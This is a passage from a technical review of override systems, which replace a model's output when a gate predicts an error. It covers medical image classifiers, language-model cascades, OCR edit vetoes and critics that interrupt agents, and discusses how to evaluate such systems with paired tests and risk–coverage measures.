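Both classifiers are trained on the base model's outputs on its own training images, which, as discussed earlier, are a poor source of errors. The severity classifier has less training data because it uses only the errors. If the pet model was right on 99% of its training images, the severity classifier would have about 74 examples for 37 breeds.

Like a patch trained only on errors, the severity classifier receives correct outputs that the error classifier has flagged by mistake, and neither of its two answers fits them. The reported scores imply that the error classifier flagged about 182 skin outputs, 61 of them correct, and about 127 prostate outputs, 65 of them correct. That leaves 121 real errors for skin and 62 for prostate, and the severity classifier's reported accuracy matches 107 out of 121 and 57 out of 62. Its scores therefore seem to leave out the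 correct outputs, where a change of side does the most damage.

Its high MCC on prostate tissue is also less impressive than it looks, because there is only one benign class and so every mistaken "non-cancerous" output crosses the boundary. A rule that predicted a crossing exactly when the output was "non-cancerous" would be right for 615 of the base model's 670 errors (92%).

The comparison with a simple confidence score was unfair. The baseline flagged every output whose top probability was below the average, including about a third of the skin lesion images. The figures below follow from the reported precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the share of errors caught).

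| | Errors caught, trained classifier | Precision | Errors caught, confidence baseline | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 28% | 62% | 76% | 51% |
| Skin lesions | 39% | 67% | 72% | 45% |
| Prostate tissue | 9% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

For pets and skin lesions, the trained classifier was more precise than the baseline but flagged far fewer outputs. The baseline might have matched it with a lower confidence threshold. On prostate tissue, the baseline caught about six times as many errors at almost the same precision. The trained classifier's overall accuracy there was 68.3%, slightly below the 68.4% it would have reached by never predicting an error. The study did not test the baseline as the gate in the full system, so the baseline's effect on the final labels is unknown.

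The study reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and it does not count fixes and breaks separately. The net gain of 64 skin lesions could mean 64 fixes and no breaks, or 100 fixes and 36 breaks. A hospital would probably regard these as very different systems.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that their error prediction needs improvement, that experts have to define the harmful boundary for each task, and that rare types of error are hard to handle in larger datasets. Better image features might also prevent some of the errors. They suggest adding error costs, adjustable thresholds and calibrated confidence in future work.

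### Simpler rules that take harm into account

An organisation with access to the class probabilities may not need the two classifiers. It can apply Elkan's principle of lowest expected cost to the choice of class, as Karthik and colleagues do for image classifiers. Take the penalties from *Risk-Calibrated Learning*: 20 for a missed malignancy, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a same-side error. Suppose the base model gives a lesion probabilities of 0.70 for nevus, 0.05 for benign keratosis, 0.20 for melanoma and 0.05 for basal cell carcinoma. The expected costs of the two main answers are

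nevus: 20 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.05 = 5.05

melanoma: 5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.05 = 3.80.

The rule therefore outputs "melanoma", although "nevus" is much more likely to be right. This result depends on unequal penalties and reliable probabilities. Karthik and colleagues prove that if the penalties come from distances in a tree of classes, and so are the same in both directions, the rule never changes an answer with a probability above 0.5. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) derives similar rules for other measures of success, including rules that can return a broad category instead of a specific class.

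Thresholds set by experts have already worked on skin lesions. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) used the official ISIC 2018 test set, minus one image, with the same division into benign and malignant. Ten dermatologists each chose the probability of malignancy at which they would remove a lesion. Applying their thresholds to a fixed model raised the share of malignant lesions it would send for removal from 78.2% to an average of 88.9%. A model retrained with rewards and penalties from the same experts reached 88.0%.

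Lower thresholds also lead to more unnecessary operations. In a separate test on 524 high-risk patients with 55 early melanomas, following the model's top answer would have removed 5 melanomas, and more than three benign lesions from each of 2 patients. Using the lowest threshold that any expert proposed would have removed 27 melanomas, but also more than three benign lesions from each of 98 patients. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* does not compare its override with either kind of rule.

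A builder who keeps the two-classifier design could allow changes only from benign to malignant. This cannot increase missed cancers, though it can increase false alarms. The builder could instead set a separate threshold for each direction and require much stronger evidence before the system relabels a malignant output as benign.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also propose sending ambiguous cases to a person, but this can change the balance of errors too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. The table shows the clinicians' decisions on conditions that the AI tended to get wrong.

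| | Accuracy | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. The clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. The effect was much weaker among clinicians who had used such tools before, although the study was too small to test that difference. A hospital that estimates the benefit of deferral from clinicians' unaided decisions would miss this effect.

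## Overriding language models and agents

An image classifier returns one label with one probability, whereas a language model writes its answer token by token, with a probability for each token. None of these is the probability that the whole answer is right, and an answer may be partly right and partly wrong. A replacement may have to write thousands of tokens, so the time and computation needed to switch vary from question to question. If the model is an agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, an override at one step also affects every later step.

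### Scoring a written answer

Most cascades of language models combine the token probabilities into a single score. *Improving cascade routing for structured attribute generation with heterogeneous confidence* describes these probabilities as a common signal for deciding whether to accept an output. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, use the average entropy. For an answer of T tokens, where pₜ(c) is the probability of token c at position t, the score is

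u = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_c pₜ(c) log pₜ(c).

The gate replaces an answer when u, the average entropy per token, is high, but this average mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Suppose the model's only uncertainty in a 50-token answer is over a date, with two years equally likely. That position has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is 0.02 bits. In another answer of the same length, the model is split evenly between two equally good words at ten positions, so the average is 0.2 bits. The gate would replace the second answer before the first, although the first is far more likely to contain a mistake.

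Free text also makes it harder to collect the right-or-wrong labels that an error classifier needs. For image captions, Rabanser and colleagues asked a large language model whether each caption meant the same as a reference caption, and they warn that this judge makes mistakes too. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem but are an easier case than most real uses.

### Switching whole answers

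Joshi and colleagues applied their threshold algorithm to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The base model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. The replacement, Qwen3-32B, reasoned at length before answering. Two logistic regressions, trained on 5,000 questions, estimated each model's probability of error, and the gate scored each question by the difference between the two estimates. The researchers used another 5,000 questions to set the threshold and 2,032 to test the result, and repeated the experiment over 20 random splits.

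The larger model was wrong on 23.4% of questions. The results for random switching imply that the smaller one was wrong on about 41%.

| Error budget | Switch rate, gate | Switch rate, random | Computation, gate | Computation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 138.4 | 158.0 |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 92.7 | 114.8 |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 56.8 | 69.3 |

Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations per question. Both methods met every budget, and the gate used 12% to 19% less computation than random switching. The 25% budget leaves little choice between models because it is close to the larger model's error rate.

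These savings are probably overstated. The two regressions use hidden activations from both models, so the large model has to process every question before the gate can decide whether to use it, but the compute formula counts only the model that supplies the answer. The results also suggest that the reported figures omit this extra processing. In a second test, with a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, the gated system used 27.5 trillion operations at a switch rate of 13%, about what random switching would use at that rate.

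As a rough estimate, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so reading a 250-token question takes the large model 16 trillion operations, or 8 trillion if it stops halfway through its layers, where the gate takes its activations. Only questions that the gate doesn't switch need this extra computation, since the large model reads the others anyway. It would reduce the saving from 19% to about 16% at the 30% budget, and from 23% to about 3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model at a 13% switch rate. In the second case, longer questions would make the gate use more computation than random switching.

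Rabanser and colleagues exclude any gate that consults the large model, arguing that this defeats the purpose of a cascade. That is too strict when the large model writes long answers. In the MMLU-Pro test, Qwen3-32B used about 170 trillion operations to write a full answer, roughly ten times as many as it needed to read a 250-token question. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar had the large model check the small model's answer before the system decided whether to switch, and they report higher accuracy per unit of cost. The total cost of such a system has to include the check.

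### Training the first model's confidence

Rabanser and colleagues' own method, Gatekeeper, fine-tunes the small model so that its confidence becomes a better guide to its errors. The training loss is

L = α L_correct + (1 − α) L_incorrect.

The first term rewards high confidence on training examples that the model gets right. The second pushes the probabilities towards equality on examples it gets wrong, so in a four-choice question each choice moves towards 25%. For generated text, the loss applies to each token separately. A low α puts more weight on the second term.

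This changes the base model, so it is not strictly an override, and an organisation with a locked model can't use it directly. An organisation with access to the model's parameters could fine-tune a copy and use only its confidence score, while the original still supplied the answers. Rabanser and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

The Gatekeeper paper tested its method on cascades from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 7-billion-parameter one, using questions on science, general knowledge and school mathematics. It measured the share of the possible improvement over random switching that the gate achieved, averaged over all switch rates. On the easy and hard versions of ARC, a science test, Gatekeeper raised this share by factors of 7 and 10. Since the share can't exceed 1, the untuned score must have achieved at most a seventh of the possible improvement on the easy version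 and a tenth on the hard one. Instructing the model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help.

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) shows that the gate's score can be misleading on its own, because the better gate came with a less accurate small model. In a cascade for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the gate achieved 98.6% of the possible improvement over random switching with α = 0.1, and 66.7% with α = 0.9. But the whole system was less accurate with α = 0.1 (68.7%) than with α = 0.9 (74.4%). With ten classes, the system with the lowest α was 58.4% accurate, worse than the original small model alone (75.2%). These results use a single confidence threshold of 0.7, and a different threshold might have suited the low settings better.

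Mitra and colleagues also report a tenfold reduction in emissions on CIFAR-100, which is hard to believe. Their cascade sent 78.7% of clean images to the large model, so it should have used at least 78.7% of the large model's energy.

The main experiment degraded the images after training. With ten classes and light noise, the large model was still right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, but the gate became much worse at choosing between them. When images deteriorated gradually over 30 frames, the switch rate fell from 50.5% to 34–39%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 80–85%. The small model became more confident as its inputs got worse. With 100 classes and heavy noise, both models fell below 10% accuracy, and no gate could have helped. The experiments used only images, but any gate that relies on the base model's confidence could fail in the same way.

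### Accepting or reverting single edits

When only part of an answer is wrong, the gate can judge the parts separately. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, does this for historical newspapers and books that libraries have scanned and converted to text with optical character recognition (OCR). A language model can repair many of the resulting misreadings, but it also modernises old spellings and changes words that were right. The method, EditVeto, has three steps:

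1. A language model rewrites the whole passage.
2. A program aligns the rewrite with the OCR text, character by character, and groups neighbouring differences into edits.
3. The gate estimates the probability that each edit reduces the error. It keeps the edit if the probability is at least about 0.5, and otherwise restores the OCR text.

The rewriting model is the base model here, and the OCR text is the replacement. Switching to the OCR text takes almost no extra work because that text already exists. If the gate rejects every edit, the output is identical to the OCR text.

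The gate is itself a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters. To label its training data, Fonseca Cacho applied each edit separately to the OCR text and compared the result with a corrected transcript. Fonseca Cacho labelled an edit helpful if it reduced the error and harmful if it increased the error, and left out edits that didn't change the score, such as punctuation changes. This gave about 130,000 labelled edits, many more than the number of passages they came from.

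Knowing where the errors are is of little use if the replacement can't work on isolated fragments. Fonseca Cacho gave Qwen3-8B the exact location of every error and asked it to correct only those places, and the error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. Out of 13,167 marked places, the model changed the text in an acceptable format in only 3,261, and just 331 of those changes matched the transcript. In 970 cases, it returned the faulty text with some of the following words added. Letting the same model rewrite whole passages, and then reverting every edit outside the marked places, reduced the error rate to 2.29%.

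The main test covered 590 passages in English, French and German, with an error rate of 2.26% before correction. The gate lowered the error rate for all five language models, including two whose edits it had not seen in training, by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points. The share of passages improved minus the share made worse rose by 0.15 to 0.25. A version that used the two texts but not the rewriter's token probabilities did almost as well. This version can therefore work with a closed model, and Fonseca Cacho also applied it to entries that other teams had submitted to a 2026 competition.

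| Source of the rewrite | Error without gate | Error with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.49% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B* | 1.14% | 1.08% |
| Competition entry, BLOCR | 1.06% | 0.96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned* | 0.96% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned* | 0.72% | 0.71% |
| Competition entry, second place | 0.71% | 0.77% |
| Competition entry, winner | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The rows with an asterisk use a gate retrained on more models. They come from later rounds of testing on the same passages, so they may be slightly optimistic.

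The gate helped weak rewriters most and made the two best entries worse, since the break-even condition is harder to meet when the base model is more accurate. The gate raised the winning entry's error on seven of the eight test sets. The same threshold applied to every rewriter, although Fonseca Cacho had chosen it using edits from much less accurate rewriters. A separate threshold for each rewriter might avoid the harm. The gate also increased the error for four of the five language models on a set of French newspapers.

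Better scores could still improve the results considerably. On the main test, the gate achieved 50% to 62% of the error reduction possible from keeping every helpful edit and no others. For the fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, this ideal selection would have lowered the error to 0.52%, but the gate left it almost unchanged.

### Two negative results

Many proposed overrides try to get a better answer from the same model by checking or repairing what it has written. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026) tested 26 such procedures on small code-writing models, most with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Some chose the program whose behaviour agreed with most of the others, some predicted which programs were faulty, and some asked the model to repair its mistakes. They were compared with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several programs, here eight, and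 the system returns the first that passes the visible tests. Hidden tests then determine whether that program is correct.

None of the 26 procedures beat best-of-N given the same number of model calls. One discarded suspect programs, including 47 of the 170 correct ones that had passed the visible tests. Another predicted hidden failures with an AUROC of 0.798 but neither fixed nor broke any outputs, because the programs it would have reordered already behaved like the one best-of-N returned.

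On hard tasks, there was usually no correct program to choose. The model failed to write one in 16 attempts on 16 of 30 such tasks. İşcan also found that a stronger model leaves few detectable errors among the programs that pass the visible tests. A selector can improve the result only on tasks where the favoured program is wrong and a correct alternative is available, and such tasks were rare.

The study rules out large gains more convincingly than small ones. İşcan required at least six fixes and no breaks. The study's own test set had between 52 and 80 tasks, so a procedure that improved accuracy by five percentage points would have counted as a failure. On two larger public test sets, İşcan repeated only the comparison with selection methods. A perfect selector could have gained between 6 and 17 tasks in five of the six combinations of model and test set, but voting by behaviour gained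 at most three. These results are not evidence against replacing a small model's answer with a larger model's, because the larger model can write programs that the small one never produces.

One override in the study did work. The standard software for extracting programs from the model's output sometimes rejected correct code because the function had the wrong name or because explanatory text surrounded the code. İşcan added a more tolerant extractor that also renamed the function to match the visible tests. It ran only when no program extracted by the standard software passed those tests, so it could not replace a passing answer. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, it raised the number of solved tasks from 29 to 41 out of 164 on one public test set and from 128 to 161 out of 370 on the other, without losing any task that was already solved. The two Qwen models gained only one to four tasks because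 they made fewer formatting mistakes.

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) reports a failed confidence gate. The gate was meant to read the model's hidden activations at the end of an answer and add a cautious opening if the answer was probably wrong. On 100 questions about French cooking, the base model, Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.3 billion effective parameters), sounded confident in 91% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones.

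A logistic regression trained on those 100 answers did barely better than chance on 193 new questions, with an AUROC of 0.516. Its AUROC had been 0.683 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Averaging the activations of the last four layers raised the AUROC on the new questions only to 0.557. The same method failed on a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, but that model answered only 9 of the new questions correctly, too few for a useful test.

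The new questions were evidently harder than the original ones, although Sadasivan describes them as coming from the same distribution. Gemma was right on 58% of the original questions and 28.5% of the new ones. The failure could therefore reflect a change in the questions as well as overfitting to thousands of activation values with only 100 examples. The result shows that cross-validation on such a small set can't be trusted. Hidden activations can still contain information about errors, since Joshi and colleagues used them to build a useful gate with 5,000 training questions and a test on the same benchmark. Sadasivan also did not test larger models or classifiers other than logistic regression.

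### Interrupting an agent

Vasudev and colleagues studied overriding an agent while it works. Before each action, their critic, an error classifier based on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, uses the agent's progress to predict whether the whole task will fail. If the estimated probability of failure is above 0.6, the system either undoes the latest action and lets the agent try again (a rollback) or leaves the action in place and warns the agent that the action may lead to failure. The system can intervene up to three times per task.

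Neither intervention brings in a better model. The replacement is the same agent, continuing after an interruption.

The critic had an AUROC of 0.936 on tasks it had not seen. This estimate is uncertain because the 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, and every step in a run had the same label, the outcome of the run. Vasudev and colleagues also trained four critics with 14 billion parameters, which scored between 0.752 and 0.927. They conclude that more varied training data would help more than a larger critic, but 21 tasks are too few to rank the closer scores reliably.

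They tested three agents on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a simulated home). Each agent ran with rollbacks and with warnings, and with and without calibration of the critic's scores. The table gives average success rates, mostly over three runs.

| Test | Agent | Agent alone | With critic, four versions |
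|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

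On HotPotQA, uncalibrated rollbacks cut MiniMax's success rate by 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. MiniMax's drop is far too large to be due to chance. Part of it occurred because repeated interruptions used up the model's limited number of steps, which raised the share of questions it left unanswered from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld with uncalibrated warnings, from 5.8% to 8.6%, or about six more tasks out of 202. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 but note that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. If that p-value doesn't already account for the four versions tested, a simple correction would raise it to 0.056. The critic was not trained on any ALFWorld tasks, so its AUROC of 0.936 doesn't measure its accuracy on them.

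### Why an accurate critic did not help

The critic ranked outcomes well but raised many false alarms. In one run of Qwen on HotPotQA, the system intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent alone failed on only 42. It therefore interrupted the agent on at least 36 questions that the agent would have answered correctly. Earlier interventions probably caused some of the later ones, since an unnecessary interruption can send the agent on a long search that then looks like a failure.

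Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values for Qwen on HotPotQA, using calibrated rollbacks.

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |
| Points below the agent alone | 6 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The results vary across thresholds without a clear pattern, and with 100 questions much of the variation is probably chance. They give no good reason to prefer a threshold of 0.7 to one of 0.8, but no threshold did better than never overriding the agent.

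The critic was also hardly better than random interventions. Random interventions at the same rate gave a success rate of 49.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its usual threshold. Intervening at random on 20% of steps gave 48.3%, and doing so on 50% of steps gave 41.7%. A rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step gave 53.0%, close to the critic's best result of 54.0%.

Timing mattered because many correct answers came immediately. Vasudev and colleagues found cases where the critic turned a success into a failure, and in all of them the agent alone had succeeded within its first two steps. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the romanised word, and the answer was marked wrong. On another question, the agent could name the actor from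 *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*, but interventions led it to search repeatedly until it ran out of steps without answering.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening during the first two steps, a delay that recovered two to three points. Waiting longer can remove the benefit in settings where interventions help. On ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded 4.3% of the time with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, no better than the agent alone.

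To find the most that better prediction could achieve, they calculated the result of intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and always choosing the better result.

| Agent, HotPotQA | Alone | Rollbacks with perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
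| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction would remove all the breaks, so the gain would depend only on how many failures the rollbacks can fix. The table implies recovery rates of 18% for Qwen, 16% for GLM and 11% for MiniMax. A better critic would prevent the harm, but large gains would need a better replacement. Running the agent twice could gain more, but it requires a judge that can recognise the better run, which the critic could not do reliably. When one run succeeded and the other failed, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

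The last column also shows how much an agent's results vary without any intervention. On a second run, Qwen succeeded on about 11 questions that it had failed the first time. The run with 78 heavily interrupted questions had 7 fixes and 11 breaks. Repeating the task could have changed as many outcomes by chance, so these counts alone are not evidence that the interventions harmed Qwen.

### Differences between agents and the pilot test

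Vasudev and colleagues attribute GLM's resilience partly to calibration, which reduced interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. But GLM did just as well on HotPotQA with uncalibrated rollbacks as it did alone, so fewer interruptions can't be the main explanation. The two agents seem to respond differently to interruptions.

Replacing the standard warning in the interruption with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone. The same change lowered MiniMax's rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

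The paper's counts of fixes and breaks do not explain the difference between agents either. For MiniMax, one table lists 61 fixes and 62 breaks across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but the ratio in the text is 7.3 breaks per fix. Because these figures conflict, the measured success rates are safer evidence.

Because agents differ so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend the 50-task pilot described earlier. On ALFWorld, it correctly predicted that interventions would help Qwen, but it overestimated the benefit. The pilot's rates imply a gain of

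0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, rollbacks gained 2.1 points without calibration and 1.1 with it. Qwen alone had also succeeded on 10.7% of the pilot tasks, almost twice its rate in the full test.

A pilot of this size is much better at detecting serious harm than small gains. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, which the builder would probably notice. A gain of 2.8 points would add one or two successes, and the number of successes can easily change by more than that between two runs of the same agent.

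## Measuring an override before and after deployment

Evaluating an override requires measuring both how well the gate detects the base model's errors and whether the whole system makes fewer errors than the base model alone. Detection measures such as AUROC cover only the first, because they don't account for the replacement output. In the agent study by Vasudev and colleagues, a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 lowered one agent's success rate by 26 points.

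The earlier gate fires on 150 of 1,000 images and catches 60 of the base model's 100 errors. If a radiologist corrects 38 of those 60 errors but changes 8 of the 90 correct labels to wrong ones, the total falls to 70 errors. If a cheaper replacement corrects 20 and introduces 27 new errors, the total rises to 107. The gate scores the same on every measure of error detection in both cases.

### Counting fixes and breaks

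The basic measurement is to run the base model and the override on the same labelled cases and compare their outputs one by one. These are the results for the 150 overridden images with the radiologist as the replacement:

| | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 82 | 8 (breaks) |
| Base model wrong | 38 (fixes) | 22 |

The net gain is 30 correct labels, or 3 percentage points over all 1,000 images. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain it. The test uses only the 46 images where one system was right and the other wrong. If the override made no difference on average, each of the 46 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 38 to 8 is then

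p = 2 × Σᵢ₌₀⁸ C(46, i) / 2⁴⁶ ≈ 0.000009.

An approximate 95% interval for the gain is 1.7 to 4.3 points. Treating the 10% and 7% error rates as if they came from separate sets of images would give a p-value of about 0.016, which is much weaker evidence from the same data. With small counts, only a very lopsided result gives a low p-value. Five fixes and no breaks give p = 0.06, and six fixes and no breaks give p = 0.03.

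Like the confidence bounds for regions, the test assumes independent cases. It also assumes that the override caused any change in the result, but an agent's results can vary between runs even without an override, as Qwen's did on HotPotQA. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, found that the tasks on which the choice of method mattered were the ones whose results flipped between identical reruns. It recommends routinely reporting repeated runs. When an agent's results vary in this way, the builder should run both versions several times and compare their average success on each task.

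### Subgroups and directions of error

A significant overall gain can include a loss that matters more. Suppose the hospital sorts the 38 fixes and 8 breaks by the kind of error they removed or created:

| Error | Removed | Created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 35 | 1 | −34 |
| Missed pneumonia | 3 | 7 | +4 |

If a missed pneumonia adds 10 units of loss and a false alarm adds 1, as in the earlier examples, the override raises the total loss by 6 units. But a split of 3 to 7 has a p-value of 0.34, so the extra missed cases could be due to chance. To find out, the hospital needs more images of patients with pneumonia; more images of healthy patients would not help.

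The same sorting by subgroup can show where to use the override. If it produces 30 fixes and 2 breaks on images from portable machines, and 8 fixes and 6 breaks on images from fixed scanners, the evidence for a benefit comes almost entirely from the portable machines. Using the override only on portable images would keep 28 of the 30 net fixes.

For similar reasons, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the false-negative rate on critical classes as its main safety measure. It also reports macro F1, which partly corrects for the rarity of some diseases by giving every class equal weight, but notes that this average does not specifically measure clinical safety.

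### The comparisons a fair test needs

An override that beats the unchanged base model is helpful, but its gate may still be poor. The table adds other policies for the same 1,000 images. It assumes that, of the 850 labels the gate passed, the radiologist would correct 20 wrong ones and change 70 correct ones to wrong ones.

| Policy | Cases overridden | Fixes | Breaks | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
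| Never override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always replace | 1,000 | 58 | 78 | 120 |
| Random switching (average) | 150 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 103 |
| Simple confidence threshold | 150 | 33 | 9 | 76 |
| Learned gate | 150 | 38 | 8 | 70 |
| Perfect gate | 58 | 58 | 0 | 42 |

Always replacing the output tests whether the system needs a gate. Random switching at the same rate as the gate shows how much of the gain comes from choosing the right cases rather than from having a good replacement. If running the gate uses as many resources as 20 replacements, the fair comparison is random switching on 170 cases. Comparing the gate with a confidence threshold shows whether training it was worth the effort. Here the learned gate leaves six fewer errors than the threshold, but this difference needs its own paired test. If the two systems differ in correctness on 20 images and the learned gate is right on 13 of them,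 the p-value is 0.26.

Research on routers, which choose a language model for each question before any model answers, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods on more than 400,000 instances from 21 datasets and found that several recent methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores as 48.8 for choosing a model at random, 68.0 for always using the best single model, and 71.9 for the best router. Another router, RouterDC, scored 61.3, which is better than random choice but worse than sending every question to the best single model.

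Choosing the best model for each question with hindsight scored 91.6, which suggests that routers have a lot of room to improve. But chance can produce part of such a gap. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on every run. Picking the better answer afterwards gives 91% accuracy, but no gate could achieve this, because neither model is predictably better on any question. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their training seed. Chance reproduced 0.096 of the apparent hindsight advantage of 0.113. A builder can reduce the effect of chance by choosing the better system for each case on one set of runs and scoring the choice on another.

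Some of the gap may still be real. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods and found that they learn which models are generally strong but not which will succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The study suggests giving routers evidence from a first attempt at the task, and an override's gate already has that evidence.

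### Risk–coverage curves

The counts above describe a gate at one threshold. A risk–coverage curve describes its score at every threshold. As *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines the terms, coverage is the share of outputs that the gate passes, and selective risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, the builder sorts the outputs from the lowest estimated error risk to the highest and calculates the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. For the five outputs in the earlier AUROC example, this gives:

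| Outputs passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output added | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these risks, here about 0.197, and lower is better. A perfect ranking of the same outputs would score 0.13. A random ranking would score 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains, rejecting outputs in arbitrary order leaves the risk equal to that rate at every coverage.

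The curve leaves out the replacement's errors. In the hospital example, the gate passes 850 outputs with a selective risk of 4.7%, whichever replacement handles the other 150. The whole system's error rate is 7.0% with the radiologist and 10.7% with the cheaper replacement. A plot of total errors against the switch rate is therefore more useful for an override.

The area is an imperfect measure of the score because it depends on the base model's accuracy as well as on the ranking, so values from different models or datasets are hard to compare. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a proposal to rescale the area relative to its values under random and perfect rankings. In the example, the score achieves (0.40 − 0.197)/(0.40 − 0.13), or about 75%, of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

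Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error near the start of the ranking raises the risk sharply, because few outputs share the average, and it also counts at every later point. Among 1,000 outputs, an error in the safest position adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors passed by the number of all outputs, including rejected ones. The area under that curve, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors over all thresholds, and the safest error then counts only about twice as much as the middle one. For the usual count of right and wrong answers, it can be calculated from the accuracy a and the AUROC:

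AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

At 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, the AUGRC is 0.014, compared with 0.05 for random scores. Across 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a method that was worse both at classifying images and at ranking its errors had the better AURC. This happened because the other method made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

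The usual versions of AURC and AUGRC treat all errors alike, though AUGRC can weight errors by harm if the builder supplies the weights. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that AURC can give a better score to the system whose errors do more harm. Suppose two systems each make one error on the same ten patients, ranked in the same order. One raises a false alarm on the second patient, for an AURC of 0.193. The other misses pneumonia in the third patient and gets a better AURC, 0.143, although its error is ten times as harmful. Their alternative, UtilityAUC, gives each question its own error weight.

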